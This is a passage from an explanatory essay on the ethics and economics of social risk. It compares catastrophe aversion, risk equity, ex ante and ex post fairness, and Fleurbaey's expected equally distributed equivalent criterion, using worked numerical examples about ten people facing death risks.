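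Who dies with whom may matter to the victims too. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, think that dying alone is quite different from dying with others. In one of their examples, five people are on a sinking boat and the captain has two plans for using the lifeboat. Each person's risk and the probability of each death toll are the same under both plans, but only one person might die alone under the first plan, while two might under the second. Gajdos and his colleagues prefer the first plan, and propose a weaker condition than Fishburn and Straffin's that allows this preference. If they are right, that counts in favour of option C, where nobody can die alone, and against option A, where the victim always does.

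### What if the risks are not independent?

Keeney's theorem assumes that risks are independent, both before and after the planner shares them, but many dangers are not. Gajdos and his colleagues describe a hurricane that will strike one of two cities but never both, and kill everyone in the city it strikes. Suppose the chance of a hurricane is 40%, so each city has a 20% risk. The government can protect one city completely or divide its budget and halve the risk to both. Dividing the budget makes the risks equal, at 10% each. Under either plan, the chance of losing one city is 20% and the chance of losing both is zero, so here sharing the risk equally does not make a catastrophe more likely.

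Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out when the conflict holds for dependent risks. With two people, the comparison comes down to the chance that both die. If Ann's risk is p and Bob's is q, this chance is

pq + r × √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

where r is the correlation between their risks, which is zero for independent risks and negative for anti-correlated ones. A transfer of risk has two effects. It makes pq larger, as in Keeney's proof, and it may also change r. Sharing makes the death toll more catastrophic if, and only if, the whole expression rises.

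In one example, Ann has a 50% risk and Bob an independent 25% risk. A planner moves 12.5 percentage points of risk from Ann to Bob, so that both have 37.5%. The result depends on how the new risks are linked.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After, independent risks | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| After, they never die together | 25% | 75% | 0% |
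| After, they always die together | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

If the two never die together after the transfer, the planner has made their risks more equal and the death toll less catastrophic. If the correlation between their deaths is about −0.07, the death toll has the same probabilities as before. At any higher correlation, sharing the risk makes the death toll more catastrophic.

The conflict therefore holds whenever a transfer leaves the correlation unchanged or raises it, and disappears only if the correlation falls far enough. It can't disappear if Bob was perfectly safe before the transfer, because the chance that both die was already zero. The planner can then at best keep the death toll's probabilities the same, as in the hurricane example.

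Some policies make risks both more equal and more correlated. Bernard and her colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It would narrow the gap in risk between good and bad drivers, but a software fault might make all the cars crash on the same day.

Larger groups are harder to analyse because the correlations between pairs of people don't determine how many will die. The two-person result still applies if the transfer changes only how Ann's and Bob's fates are linked. If it also changes the links among everyone else, the effect could go either way. Bernard and her colleagues give an example with three people in which every pair of risks has zero correlation before and after a transfer. The transfer raises the variance of the death toll but cuts the chance that all three die from 12.5% to zero.

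### Extinction

Option C differs from the cases Keeney studied because its risks are perfectly correlated and already equal. No transfer could make them more equal, so risk equity gives a planner no reason to prefer option C to option A or B. Bernard and her colleagues cover this as a special case of their result, in which the correlation rises but nobody's own risk changes. The death toll then becomes more catastrophic without anyone's risk becoming fairer.

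So a planner who wants equal risks can consistently oppose option C, however strongly. Keeney's theorem seems to rule this out only because his planner has to express a wish for equal risks as a preference about the number of deaths.

Keeney's conflict returns if a planner can protect some people from extinction but not others. Suppose that all ten people face a one-in-nine chance of dying together, and there is enough money either to build a shelter for Ann or to cut everyone's risk to one in ten. The shelter leaves a one-in-nine chance that the other nine die, and the equal cut leaves a one-in-ten chance that all ten die, so expected deaths are 1 either way. A planner who wants equal risks will cut everyone's risk, and a catastrophe-averse planner will build the shelter. If badness is the square of the number of deaths, the difference is small, with an expected badness of 9 for the shelter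 and 10 for the equal cut. Someone who wants humanity to survive would see a much larger difference, because the shelter guarantees a survivor.

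## Should fairness be judged before or after the outcome is known?

Broome's objection to Keeney, that a fair lottery is better than choosing a victim, also applies to Harsanyi's theorem. Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) makes the point with an indivisible prize and two people with equal claims to it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the prize to one of them outright, but a planner who maximises expected total well-being is indifferent between the two.

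Fleurbaey puts numbers on the case by giving the winner a well-being of 4 and the loser 0.

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize outright | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Coin toss, heads | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Coin toss, tails | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Even a planner who dislikes inequality is indifferent between the rows, because each leaves one person with 4 and the other with 0. If the coin is better, it must be because Bob had a chance before it landed. Diamond thought that people deserve a "fair shake". In a more serious version from *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023), a doctor has one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long.

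### Scoring people's chances

A planner can reward the coin toss by taking the square root of each person's prospects, as the ex ante prioritarian did with Ann's and Bob's chances of survival. The general form of this method is the *ex ante egalitarian criterion*:

W = f(EU₁) + f(EU₂) + … + f(EUₙ)

Here f is a function that flattens out as it rises, such as the square root, so improving someone's prospects from 0 to 0.1 adds more to the score than improving them from 0.9 to 1. In Diamond's case the coin toss gives each person an expected well-being of 2, for a score of √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. Giving Ann the prize outright scores √4 + √0 = 2.

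In options A, B and C all ten people have an expected well-being of 0.9, so each option scores 10 × √0.9 = 9.49. Option D scores 9, because nine people are safe and Ann is certain to die. If Ann shared her risk with Bob alone, so that each had a 50% chance of dying, the score would rise to 9.41.

This criterion depends on who carries the risk but, like every ex ante criterion, not on whether people die together. It can even make a risk of extinction more acceptable than the utilitarian criterion does. A 19% chance that all ten die scores 10 × √0.81 = 9, the same as option D, in which Ann is certain to die. Under the utilitarian criterion, a 10% chance that all ten die would be as bad as Ann's certain death. With eight billion people, a 19% chance of extinction would be no worse than the certain death of 800 million people, if everyone knew beforehand who they were.

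Equal chances are fair only if people have equal claims. Bovens describes two admission tests for a course with two places and three applicants. One test reliably picks the best two, while the other leaves much to chance. The second test spreads the risk of rejection more evenly, but the reliable one is clearly better. Bovens also compares base jumpers with urban cyclists, supposing that equal numbers of each die. The danger of base jumping falls mostly on a few daredevils, but they chose it. Spending the safety budget on the cyclists could therefore be reasonable even though each cyclist's risk is smaller. These considerations don't affect our example if the ten people have equal claims to live.

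### Would a fair planner keep drawing lots?

Suppose the planner chooses option A and the lottery picks Ann, but nobody has died yet. The planner now faces option D, which scores 9. Drawing again would return the planner to option A, which scores 9.49. The same reasoning applies after every later draw, so the planner never carries out a result. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*, because the planner makes a plan and then no longer wants to follow it, despite learning nothing unexpected.

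The inconsistency can cause extra deaths as well as delay. After the lottery has picked Ann, the planner would agree to a new draw with an 85% chance of killing two people and a 15% chance of killing one. Each person's risk in that draw is 18.5%, so it scores 10 × √0.815 = 9.03, compared with 9 if Ann dies. But before the first draw, the same planner would have rejected a plan to redraw this way, because accepting the first result scores 9.49.

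The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that the objection assumes its own conclusion by taking for granted that, once the lottery is over, the planner should ignore the risks people have already borne. But anyone who prefers the lottery to naming a victim believes that an outcome's value can depend on what else might have happened. Such a planner can remember that Ann had the same chance as everyone else, and so has no reason to draw again. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), a paper on theories of choice that depart from expected utility, called Machina's argument "quite compelling".

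Fleurbaey mentions a related proposal by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, which is to calculate everyone's expected well-being at one relevant time and let later decisions depend on what has happened since. In our example, the planner would use the time just before the first draw.

The relevant time is often less obvious. Suppose Ann faces a 20% risk only because she was born beside a power plant. If the planner judges fairness from before her birth, she had the same chance as anyone else of being born somewhere safer, so there is no unfairness to correct. If the planner judges it from today, they should shift the risk away from her. Machina's reply allows past chances to count but doesn't settle which ones should.

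People don't seem to settle this consistently either. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), participants divided lottery tickets between two equally deserving households. One household already held ten red tickets, and participants had ten blue tickets to give out. Most gave all the blue tickets to the other household, giving each a 50% chance of winning. Some participants then learned that the winning ticket was blue and could reallocate the blue tickets. The most common choice was to split them equally. Someone who always splits them after learning this gives the first household a 75% chance overall, because it wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

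Participants who wanted equal chances overall should have wanted to rule out the second decision in advance. Roughly 40% did prefer to commit themselves, and roughly 30% preferred to stay flexible. But those who tended to switch were also more likely to want flexibility, and many who committed may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of equalising people's positions whenever chance has made them unequal. People who follow this rule at every stage are not changing their minds. Applied to option A, however, the rule would again require another draw once the lottery had picked Ann. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that societies behave similarly, setting up policies to equalise opportunities and then undoing them when winners and losers emerge.

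Dynamic inconsistency may not be irrational at all. Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious about money or health, but not to value a gamble for anything beyond its possible outcomes. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if someone does value a gamble in its own right, worse outcomes alone don't show that their later choices are irrational. A planner who values fair lotteries in themselves could use this defence, but it would be harder to accept when someone else bears the worse outcome, as the second person who died in the repeated draw did.

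### Can a lottery be better if none of its results are?

Another objection doesn't require a second draw. Under the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of rational choice, we should prefer an option now if we would prefer it whether we learned that an event will happen or that it won't. Bradley and Stefánsson use a similar condition, State Dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however the world turns out.

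In Diamond's case, if the coin lands heads, naming Ann is as good as tossing the coin, since she gets the prize under both options. If it lands tails, naming Ann is still as good, since a prize for Ann is as good as a prize for Bob. So naming Ann must be at least as good as tossing the coin, which Diamond denies.

Fleurbaey defends the condition by imagining an adviser who shares our values about final results and already knows what will happen. We would be foolish to ignore the adviser's recommendation. If the adviser would recommend the same option whatever happens, we can choose it without asking.

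The example becomes more awkward if the planner is more averse to inequality. With a cube root in place of the square root, option D still scores 9, but a lottery that kills two of the ten at random scores 10 × ∛0.8 = 9.28. The planner would then choose two certain deaths over one, because nobody knows in advance who the two will be. The adviser could object that two people will die whatever the draw, while option D would kill only one. Fleurbaey's climate example has the same structure.

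In *Uncertainty and fairness* (1984) and later work, Broome replied to Diamond by arguing that unfair treatment is itself part of what happens to a person. Losing after a fair draw and losing without one are therefore different outcomes, so a planner can prefer the draw without breaking the sure-thing principle.

Suppose that dying without having had an equal chance is 0.2 units of well-being worse than dying after a fair lottery. Option D then has a total of 8.8, while option A still has an expected total of 9, so a utilitarian planner can prefer the lottery. The planner also has no reason to draw again, because Ann's death after a fair draw already counts as a fair outcome. Broome and Machina both let the past matter, but Broome includes it in the description of what happens to Ann, while Machina includes it in the planner's preferences.

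Broome's reply leaves it unclear what else may go into the description. A planner who dislikes catastrophes could claim that dying along with everyone else is a worse fate than dying alone, and so present that dislike as a fact about each victim's well-being. Unless we have an independent reason to think that the victims are worse off, this lets the theory fit any ranking. The case for including unfairness is stronger, because Ann could reasonably complain about being singled out. It is hard to see what any of the ten in option C could complain of that the victim in option A could not.

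Adding fairness to outcomes also creates a problem for expected utility theory, which it is meant to defend. The theory requires us to rank all lotteries over the possible outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to "die after a fair draw". But if she is certain to die, the draw wasn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Broome that we have to describe outcomes carefully, but they question whether we can redescribe them to fit Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

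Their own solution is to treat chances as things that people can value in themselves. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, the lottery is worth 1.2 in total, more than giving the kidney to either patient outright. But if the patients dislike risk so much that a 50% chance is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each, the lottery is worth 0.5, and a planner who adds up the value of people's prospects should not hold it.

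Bradley and Stefánsson show more generally that if a planner respects the ex ante Pareto principle, a lottery for a prize is better than giving it directly to one person only if the planner dislikes inequality more than the people involved dislike risk. Suppose the prize is $100, and the planner thinks that giving Ann $100 and Bob nothing is as good as giving them $40 each. If Ann and Bob both value an even chance of the money at $50, the lottery is as good as giving them $50 each, so it is better than giving the $100 to one of them. If they both value the chance at $30, the lottery is worse.

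All of these proposals change the comparison between options A and D but leave A, B and C tied, so Diamond's objection gives no reason to think that extinction is worse than scattered deaths.

### Judging the lives people end up with

Equal chances can still lead to very unequal lives, and some philosophers think this matters even when the lottery was fair. On the ex post view, the planner first judges each possible outcome, including how well-being is distributed in it, and then averages over outcomes. Bovens points out that the name "ex post" is slightly misleading, because the planner still has to choose before anyone knows what will happen.

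The two views differ if Ann and Bob can share the prize with a small loss, so that each has a well-being of 1.9 for certain instead of a coin toss between 4 and 0. Both prefer the coin toss, since its expected value is 2. If we add up the square roots of each person's expected well-being, as the ex ante egalitarian criterion does, the toss also scores higher, 2.83 to 2.76. If we add up the square roots of their final well-being instead, sharing still scores 2.76, but the toss scores only 2 because one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

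One form of *ex post prioritarianism* takes the square root of each person's final well-being, adds these up over people and then averages the totals over the possible outcomes. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and the legal scholar Matthew Adler have defended versions of the view. They argue that a person's claim to help depends on how badly off that person actually ends up, and that an earlier chance of something better does nothing for someone who lost.

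Such a view doesn't distinguish between our ten people's options. The square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, so each final outcome's score is the number of survivors. The table compares this view with the utilitarian and ex ante egalitarian criteria, and with a planner who considers only the worst-off person in each outcome.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian criterion | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
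| Ex ante egalitarian, square root | 9.49 | 9.49 | 9.49 | 9 |
| Ex post prioritarian, square root | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected well-being of the worst-off person | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the rule in the last row separates options A, B and C. It ranks option C first because somebody is certain to die in option A, while in option C there is a 90% chance that even the worst-off person lives. Fleurbaey's criterion, the expected equally distributed equivalent, is similar to this rule but less extreme. Ex post prioritarianism gives extra weight to badly off people, but it evaluates each person separately before adding up the results, so it can't take account of the inequality in option A or the catastrophe in option C.

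Whether inequality should count so heavily may depend on what is at stake. Bovens suggests that a planner may worry most about unequal outcomes if the bad result is a ruinous medical bill, but most about a catastrophe if it is death. When people share a financial loss, each usually loses less. But in option C, a bad roll leaves the ten equal only because all of them die, and none of them is better off than the victim in option A.

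### When the planner overrules everyone

Ex post prioritarianism can reject a gamble that everyone affected wants to take when the outcomes include something between health and death. Suppose all ten people will be ill for the rest of their lives, with a well-being of 0.7 each, unless they take a treatment together. The treatment has an 80% chance of curing all of them and a 20% chance of killing all of them. Each person's expected well-being is 0.8 with the treatment, so all ten want it. An ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being gives the illness a score of 10 × √0.7 = 8.37 and the treatment an expected score of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and so rejects the treatment.

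Overruling people is easier to justify when their gamble would leave some of them much worse off than others, as in the coin toss between 4 and 0. Here everyone ends up equal whatever happens, so Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify such paternalism. In effect, the planner is being more cautious with the ten people's lives than they would be themselves.

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used a similar case to argue against prioritarianism itself. They considered one person who faces a risk and has to choose between treatments. If only that person's prospects matter, a well-meaning stranger choosing for them should pick the treatment with the best expected result, giving no extra weight to the possibility that they end up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think extra weight is appropriate when several people's interests conflict, because someone who will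 be worse off then has a claim against someone who will be better off. A group that lives or dies together is more like the single person, since there are no survivors for the dead to have claims against.

A prioritarian can reply that being badly off is bad in itself, whether or not anyone else is better off, and accept that the planner will sometimes refuse gambles that everyone wants. Rabinowicz does this, and his view respects what is better for each person when there is no risk, but not always when there is.

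The extra caution does lower the extinction risk that a planner will tolerate. All ten people would accept up to a 30% chance of death to escape the illness, but the prioritarian planner accepts at most 1 − √0.7, or 16.3%. This is still not catastrophe aversion, because the planner objects to the chance that a person ends up dead, however many others die at the same time. If the treatment worked independently for each person, the expected score would again be 8, and the limit would still be 16.3%.

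### Lotteries that societies accept

Public policy follows neither view consistently. Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?* that democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post. Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. Courts interpret the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to mean that everyone is subject to the same laws, so an equal chance of being subject to different laws would not satisfy it.

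But Americans also accept random tax audits, drug tests, airport searches and jury summonses, as well as the Green Card lottery. During the Vietnam War the government drafted soldiers by lottery, which is close to option A, since equal chances led to very unequal dangers. In a randomised medical trial, people with the same illness receive different treatments by design, which medical ethics permits only while doctors don't know which treatment is better. These examples suggest that people will accept unequal results from equal chances for some purposes. They don't show that people see the results as fair, since the practical benefits of juries, audits and trials could also explain why people accept them.

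Manski himself is interested in dividing a population between treatments when nobody knows which works better. Suppose our ten people have a fatal disease and there are two drugs. One cures it and the other is useless, but nobody knows which is which or how likely either is to be the cure. If everyone takes the same drug, either all ten live or all ten die. If a lottery gives five people each drug, exactly five die.

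Manski recommends choosing the division that minimises the largest possible *regret*, meaning the gap between the result and the best one available. Giving everyone the same drug could lead to ten deaths that the other drug would have prevented. Splitting the group leads to five such deaths whichever drug works, so its maximum regret is smaller. Both policies treat people equally ex ante, but only the single drug treats them equally ex post. A planner whose priority was avoiding unequal fates would therefore give everyone the same drug and risk losing all ten.

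## What does Fleurbaey's criterion say about everyone dying together?

A planner who gives ten patients the same drug, so that they live or die together, cares about how equal their final situations are. Judging each outcome only by its worst-off person has the same effect, but ignores how many others die. Fleurbaey published a milder criterion in 2010 and called it the *expected equally distributed equivalent*. It has two steps:

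1. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of well-being which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution.
2. The planner averages these levels over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability.

In the most familiar version, the equally distributed equivalent of one outcome is

e = φ⁻¹([φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n)

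and the score of an option is

W = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

Here φ is a function that flattens out as it rises, and φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Fleurbaey leaves the choice of φ open. The square root is convenient for the ten-person example, but neither it nor the scores below come from his paper.

If nine people live and one dies, the average of the square roots of their well-being is 0.9, and squaring that gives 0.81. The planner therefore considers one death among ten as bad as an illness that lowers everyone's well-being from 1 to 0.81. Average well-being is 0.9, so the inequality lowers the outcome's value by another 0.09. In general, an outcome's value is the square of the share of people who survive.

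| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average well-being | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion, square root | 0.81 | 0.819 | 0.90 |

Under Fleurbaey's criterion, option C is the best of the three and option A the worst, the opposite of a catastrophe-averse ranking. Option C would be as bad as option A if the chance that everyone dies rose from 10% to 19%. With eight billion people, the certain death of 800 million would be as bad as a 19% chance of extinction.

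Fleurbaey's criterion gives 19% whether or not people know beforehand who will die, because options A and D both end with nine people alive and one dead. The ex ante egalitarian criterion gave 19% only if everyone knew. Fleurbaey avoids Diamond's objection by assuming, as Broome proposed, that the well-being numbers already include whatever a fair lottery adds. An earlier draft, *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006), suggests instead that a planner could count the time spent hoping as part of each life, since a person who hopes to win has a better life until the draw than one who knows they will lose. It would then be best to hold the draw as late as possible, and there would be no reason to repeat it.

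### Why score options this way?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves egalitarians with a choice "between irrationality and paternalism", as Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) put it. Fleurbaey tries to avoid the first and keep the second to a minimum. His criterion follows from three conditions:

1. **Dominance.** An option that never turns out worse than another is at least as good.
2. **Pareto without risk.** If everyone is better off in one certain outcome than in another, the first is better.
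3. **Pareto for equal risk.** If everyone is certain to end up equally well off under each of two options, and everyone prefers the first, then the first is better.

The proof starts from the second condition, which guarantees that every outcome has an equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, we can replace each outcome with its equivalent without changing how good the option is. In option B, for example, we can replace one death with everyone having 0.81, and two deaths with everyone having 0.64. Everyone is then equally well off in every outcome, so the third condition applies and the planner must follow each person's expected well-being, which is the probability-weighted average of the equally distributed equivalents.

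None of the three conditions requires the planner to maximise expected utility. The planner averages over outcomes because the people themselves do. A group that is certain to end up equal is like one person taking a gamble. Ex ante egalitarian criteria violate dominance, as the climate example showed. Ex post prioritarianism violates the third condition, which is why the prioritarian planner refused the treatment that all ten people wanted. Fleurbaey's criterion gives that treatment 0.8 and the illness 0.7, so his planner accepts the treatment.

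Fleurbaey also looks for criteria that respect people's preferences more often. In one family, the planner ranks people from worst off to best off within each outcome and gives each successive person less weight. This planner follows unanimous preferences whenever a risk cannot change who is better off than whom. With weights falling from 10 for the worst off to 1 for the best off, options A, B and C score 0.818, 0.826 and 0.90, close to the square-root scores.

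A drawback of Fleurbaey's approach is that people who face no risk, including the dead, can affect how a planner ranks other people's risks. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that removing the influence of the dead leaves only the utilitarian criterion and a special multiplicative one.

### A planner who knows that someone will lose

Fleurbaey's planner can still overrule people when a gamble is likely to leave them unequal. Suppose the same treatment works independently for each of the ten. Everyone still has an 80% chance of a cure and wants to take it, but the score falls to 0.656 because some will probably live while others die. The planner therefore prefers to leave all ten ill, which scores 0.7.

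Fleurbaey defends this by comparing what people want before and after they know the result. Ann and Bob can each have 2 units of well-being for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Both are indifferent before the toss, but whoever is going to lose would choose the certain 2 if they knew. Economists normally give more weight to what people want when they are well informed, so Fleurbaey thinks a planner need not defer to a preference that exists only because Ann and Bob don't know who will lose.

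The planner doesn't know who will lose either, but in his 2006 draft Fleurbaey argues that an impartial planner doesn't need to. He imagines replacing the coin with a device that already has the winner's name written on it, where nobody can read it. If the planner would make the same judgement whichever name it was, reading the name wouldn't change that judgement. So the planner already has all the relevant information, while Ann and Bob are both wrong to think they have an even chance.

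The argument doesn't apply to option C, because the planner knows no more than the ten people about whether the die will land on a 1, and so about how many will die. Fleurbaey therefore lets the ten people's preferences decide, whereas his planner overrules them when the deaths are scattered.

The planner's knowledge is less clearly a reason to side with the losers. If Ann and Bob knew the result, the winner would want the toss as much as the loser wanted the certain 2. A utilitarian with the same information would be indifferent. Fleurbaey's argument weakens the case for deferring to uninformed preferences, but the extra weight on the loser must come from a separate belief that inequality is bad. Someone who doubts that belief could accept everything he says about information and still rank options A, B and C equally.

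Fleurbaey also separates judging a result from deciding what to allow. A planner might regret the inequality that a risky treatment creates and still think that banning the treatment would be worse. However, Fleurbaey doesn't accept that people who choose a risk are responsible for how it turns out, because he thinks they choose only their chances.

### When people differ in their attitudes to risk

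Fleurbaey's formula uses each well-being number both to compare people with one another and to work out which gambles each person would accept. He acknowledges that one number may not be able to do both. *A New Puzzle in the Social Evaluation of Risk* (2021) finds a contradiction between dominance, respect for individual preferences, and the idea that someone's attitude to risk shouldn't affect how well off they are when they face no risk.

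The contradiction shows up with two people, Ann and Bob, who have the same illness and could take a treatment that would either cure or kill them. Ann would take it only if the chance of a cure were above 70%, while Bob would accept anything above 50%. Suppose the planner considers them equally badly off now, since neither is taking a risk yet. Suppose also that they would be equally well off if cured and equally badly off if dead.

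Now both receive a treatment with a 60% chance of success. Each outcome is equally good for Ann and Bob, so by dominance their prospects under the treatment are equally good. But Ann prefers being ill to having the treatment and Bob prefers the reverse, so the same illness would have to be both better and worse than the treatment.

The planner must give something up, perhaps by treating Ann's illness as 0.7 and Bob's as 0.5, although they differ only in that Ann is more cautious. The puzzle doesn't affect options A, B and C, because the ten people can only live in good health or die, and nobody's attitude to risk changes the ranking of those two outcomes. It matters when the planner compares extinction with illness or lower incomes and needs to know how good these intermediate outcomes are.

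### Does inequality aversion favour dying together?

Everyone ends up equal in option C whatever happens, so option C scores 0.9 under every criterion that satisfies Fleurbaey's three conditions. Only the badness of a single death varies between these criteria, and the table shows how it depends on φ.

| How the planner treats inequality | Score if one of ten dies | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
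| Prefers it (φ squares well-being) | 0.949 | 5.1% |
| Ignores it (utilitarian) | 0.90 | 10% |
| Dislikes it (square root) | 0.81 | 19% |
| Dislikes it more (cube root) | 0.729 | 27.1% |
| Considers only the worst-off person | 0 | 100% |

So the three conditions alone do not determine whether a planner should be catastrophe averse. The planner in the first row satisfies them and is catastrophe averse, but only because that planner likes inequality. If expected deaths are equal, a planner who dislikes inequality will always prefer that everyone share the same fate, and the more they dislike inequality, the more extinction risk they will accept to prevent scattered deaths. Fairness between people alive now therefore gives no reason to think extinction especially bad, and a planner who applied Fleurbaey's criterion to AI could accept more extinction risk than a utilitarian would.

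Fleurbaey thinks this conclusion is reasonable. He finds it intuitive that a danger certain to kill someone is worse than one that will probably kill nobody. He admits it is less intuitive that a danger killing everyone or no one is better than independent risks, but he attributes this to an "illusion" of catastrophe avoidance. Like Keeney, he objects to concentrating risk on a few people, which catastrophe aversion can require.

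In his 2006 draft, Fleurbaey tries to expose the illusion by considering small gains. He thinks a 1/n chance that all n people win $10 is obviously fairer than giving $10 to one of them for certain. By symmetry, a 1/n chance that all n people lose $10 should be better than one person losing $10 for certain. He argues that dying early is just a bigger loss, so the same judgement should hold.

This argument is persuasive only for someone who is more confident in their judgment about the $10 than in their judgment about the deaths. A utilitarian is indifferent in both cases. Someone who is sure that one death is better than a 10% chance of ten could reply that choices about small sums of money are a poor guide to choices about deaths.

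Fleurbaey describes two ways to make sense of that reply. One is *triage*, in which the planner stops caring about equality when losses are large and tries to limit how many people suffer them. Such a planner might think it less bad for one person to die painfully than for two to die without pain. The planner could still prefer equality for gains and small losses.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage, studies planners who care more about fairness in bad times than in good, and planners who care less. Fleurbaey's triage planner would be an extreme case of the second kind, because ranking option A above option C requires the planner to prefer unequal losses, not just to care less about equality.

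The other way involves descendants. Suppose each single death prevents q births, but the death of everyone prevents far more than q births per person because humanity ends. It may then be reasonable to prefer one certain death to a 1/n chance that all n people die.

### Independent risks to two people

Bovens and Fleurbaey study cases in which each person either lives or dies. They start with two people whose risks are independent, and classify ways of judging the people's prospects beforehand and the results afterwards. They find that aims about prospects and aims about results are easier to satisfy together in these cases than when people's well-being can take many values.

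A short calculation helps to explain why. Let s and t be Ann's and Bob's chances of survival, and let θ be the value of an outcome in which exactly one of them lives, on a scale where both living is 1 and both dying is 0. If their risks are independent, the expected score is

θ(s + t) + (1 − 2θ)st

This depends only on each person's own chance of survival, so the planner can judge final outcomes and still compare prospects person by person. If θ is below one half, the planner dislikes unequal fates and, as in Keeney's proof, prefers to share risks equally. If θ is above one half, the planner is catastrophe averse and prefers to concentrate the risk.

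With the square root, θ is a quarter. In the power plant example, leaving Ann with the whole 20% risk scores 0.85, and sharing it with Bob as two independent 10% risks scores 0.855. If Ann and Bob instead faced a 10% chance of dying together, the score would be 0.90. The formula doesn't apply to that option, because st equals the chance that both survive only if their risks are independent. Bovens and Fleurbaey extend their analysis to larger groups and to dependent risks.

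### Counting whole lives

So far, everyone who dies has had a well-being of 0, as if their life before death didn't count. Fleurbaey notes in the 2006 draft that a death only shortens a life and doesn't usually make the whole life bad. He suggests it may be irrational to treat death differently from other losses of well-being. *Fair Retirement Under Risky Lifetime* supports considering whole lives on the grounds that people arguably care about what they achieve in life, not what they expected to achieve. On that view, only an ex post approach accounts for the inequality between people who live long and people who die young.

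Suppose each of the ten has already had 60% of the well-being that a full life would bring, so a person who dies now ends at 0.6 and a survivor at 1. With the square root, options A, B and C score 0.9554, 0.9559 and 0.9600. The order hasn't changed, but the equivalent extinction risk for one certain death falls from 19% to 11.1%, because the gap between the person who dies and the survivors is smaller. The earlier 19% would apply to ten newborns.

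The ranking of the options also stays the same if the ten people are of different ages. The square-root formula adds up the square roots of everyone's lifetime well-being and squares the total. Squaring produces a product for every pair of people, and the average product is larger if the two tend to have good or bad luck together. Option C links the fates of every pair as closely as possible, while in option A one person's death guarantees the other's survival.

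But the order can change if the planner knows who will die. Suppose nine of the ten people are 75 and Bob is 95, and each would otherwise live exactly five more years. The planner measures well-being by length of life and compares Bob's certain death today with a 10% chance that all ten die today. The expected loss is five years of life in both cases. Bob's death scores 81.44 and the shared risk scores 81.40, so Bob's death is slightly less bad. He has already lived longer than anyone else will, so his death reduces inequality. The equivalent extinction risk for his death is 9.1%, compared with 10% under utilitarianism.

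The size of the effect therefore depends on the victims' ages. A planner who counts whole lives will accept a much higher extinction risk than a utilitarian would if doing so prevents scattered deaths among children, but not if it prevents deaths among people in their nineties.

### Is equality among the dead worth anything?

If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off improves a situation in one respect, even if nobody gains. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *levelling-down objection*. In option A, once the lottery has killed Ann, killing the other nine would be good in one respect, because all ten would then be equal.

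Fleurbaey's planner would never choose the deaths of the other nine, because the score would fall from 0.81 to 0. Egalitarians usually similarly reply that an outcome can be better in one respect without being better overall. But the gain in equality still offsets part of the loss, since the nine deaths reduce average well-being by 0.9 and the score by only 0.81.

The offset is largest for the last few deaths. With the square root, the first death among the ten lowers the score by 0.19, the second by 0.17, and the tenth by only 0.01. After nine deaths, the one survivor is much better off than everyone else, and that inequality disappears if the survivor dies too. The planner who squares the number of deaths has the opposite pattern, with a loss of 0.01 for the first death and 0.19 for the last.

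These numbers matter when a planner must choose between saving a few people and gambling on saving everyone. Suppose all ten will die unless the planner either opens a shelter with room for one, chosen by lottery, or attempts a rescue with a 2% chance of saving everyone. The shelter gives each person a 10% chance of survival, so all ten prefer it. But it scores 0.01 and the rescue scores 0.02, so Fleurbaey's planner chooses the rescue, leaving a 98% chance that nobody survives.

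Fleurbaey could say that the planner knows nine people will die if they use the shelter, and those nine would prefer even a 2% chance. Only the person who wins the place in the shelter would lose by switching to the rescue. Choosing the rescue follows from giving priority to the worst off, but it cuts everyone's chance of survival to a fifth because one person would otherwise outlive the rest. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of almost everyone will find this especially hard to accept.

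A planner can avoid the levelling-down objection by counting how badly off each person is without comparing people with one another, as prioritarians do. But ex post prioritarianism ranks options A, B and C equally. If the survival of nine others doesn't make Ann's death worse, the 0.09 penalty on option A disappears, and so does the reason for preferring option C.

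## What follows if society is averse to catastrophe itself?

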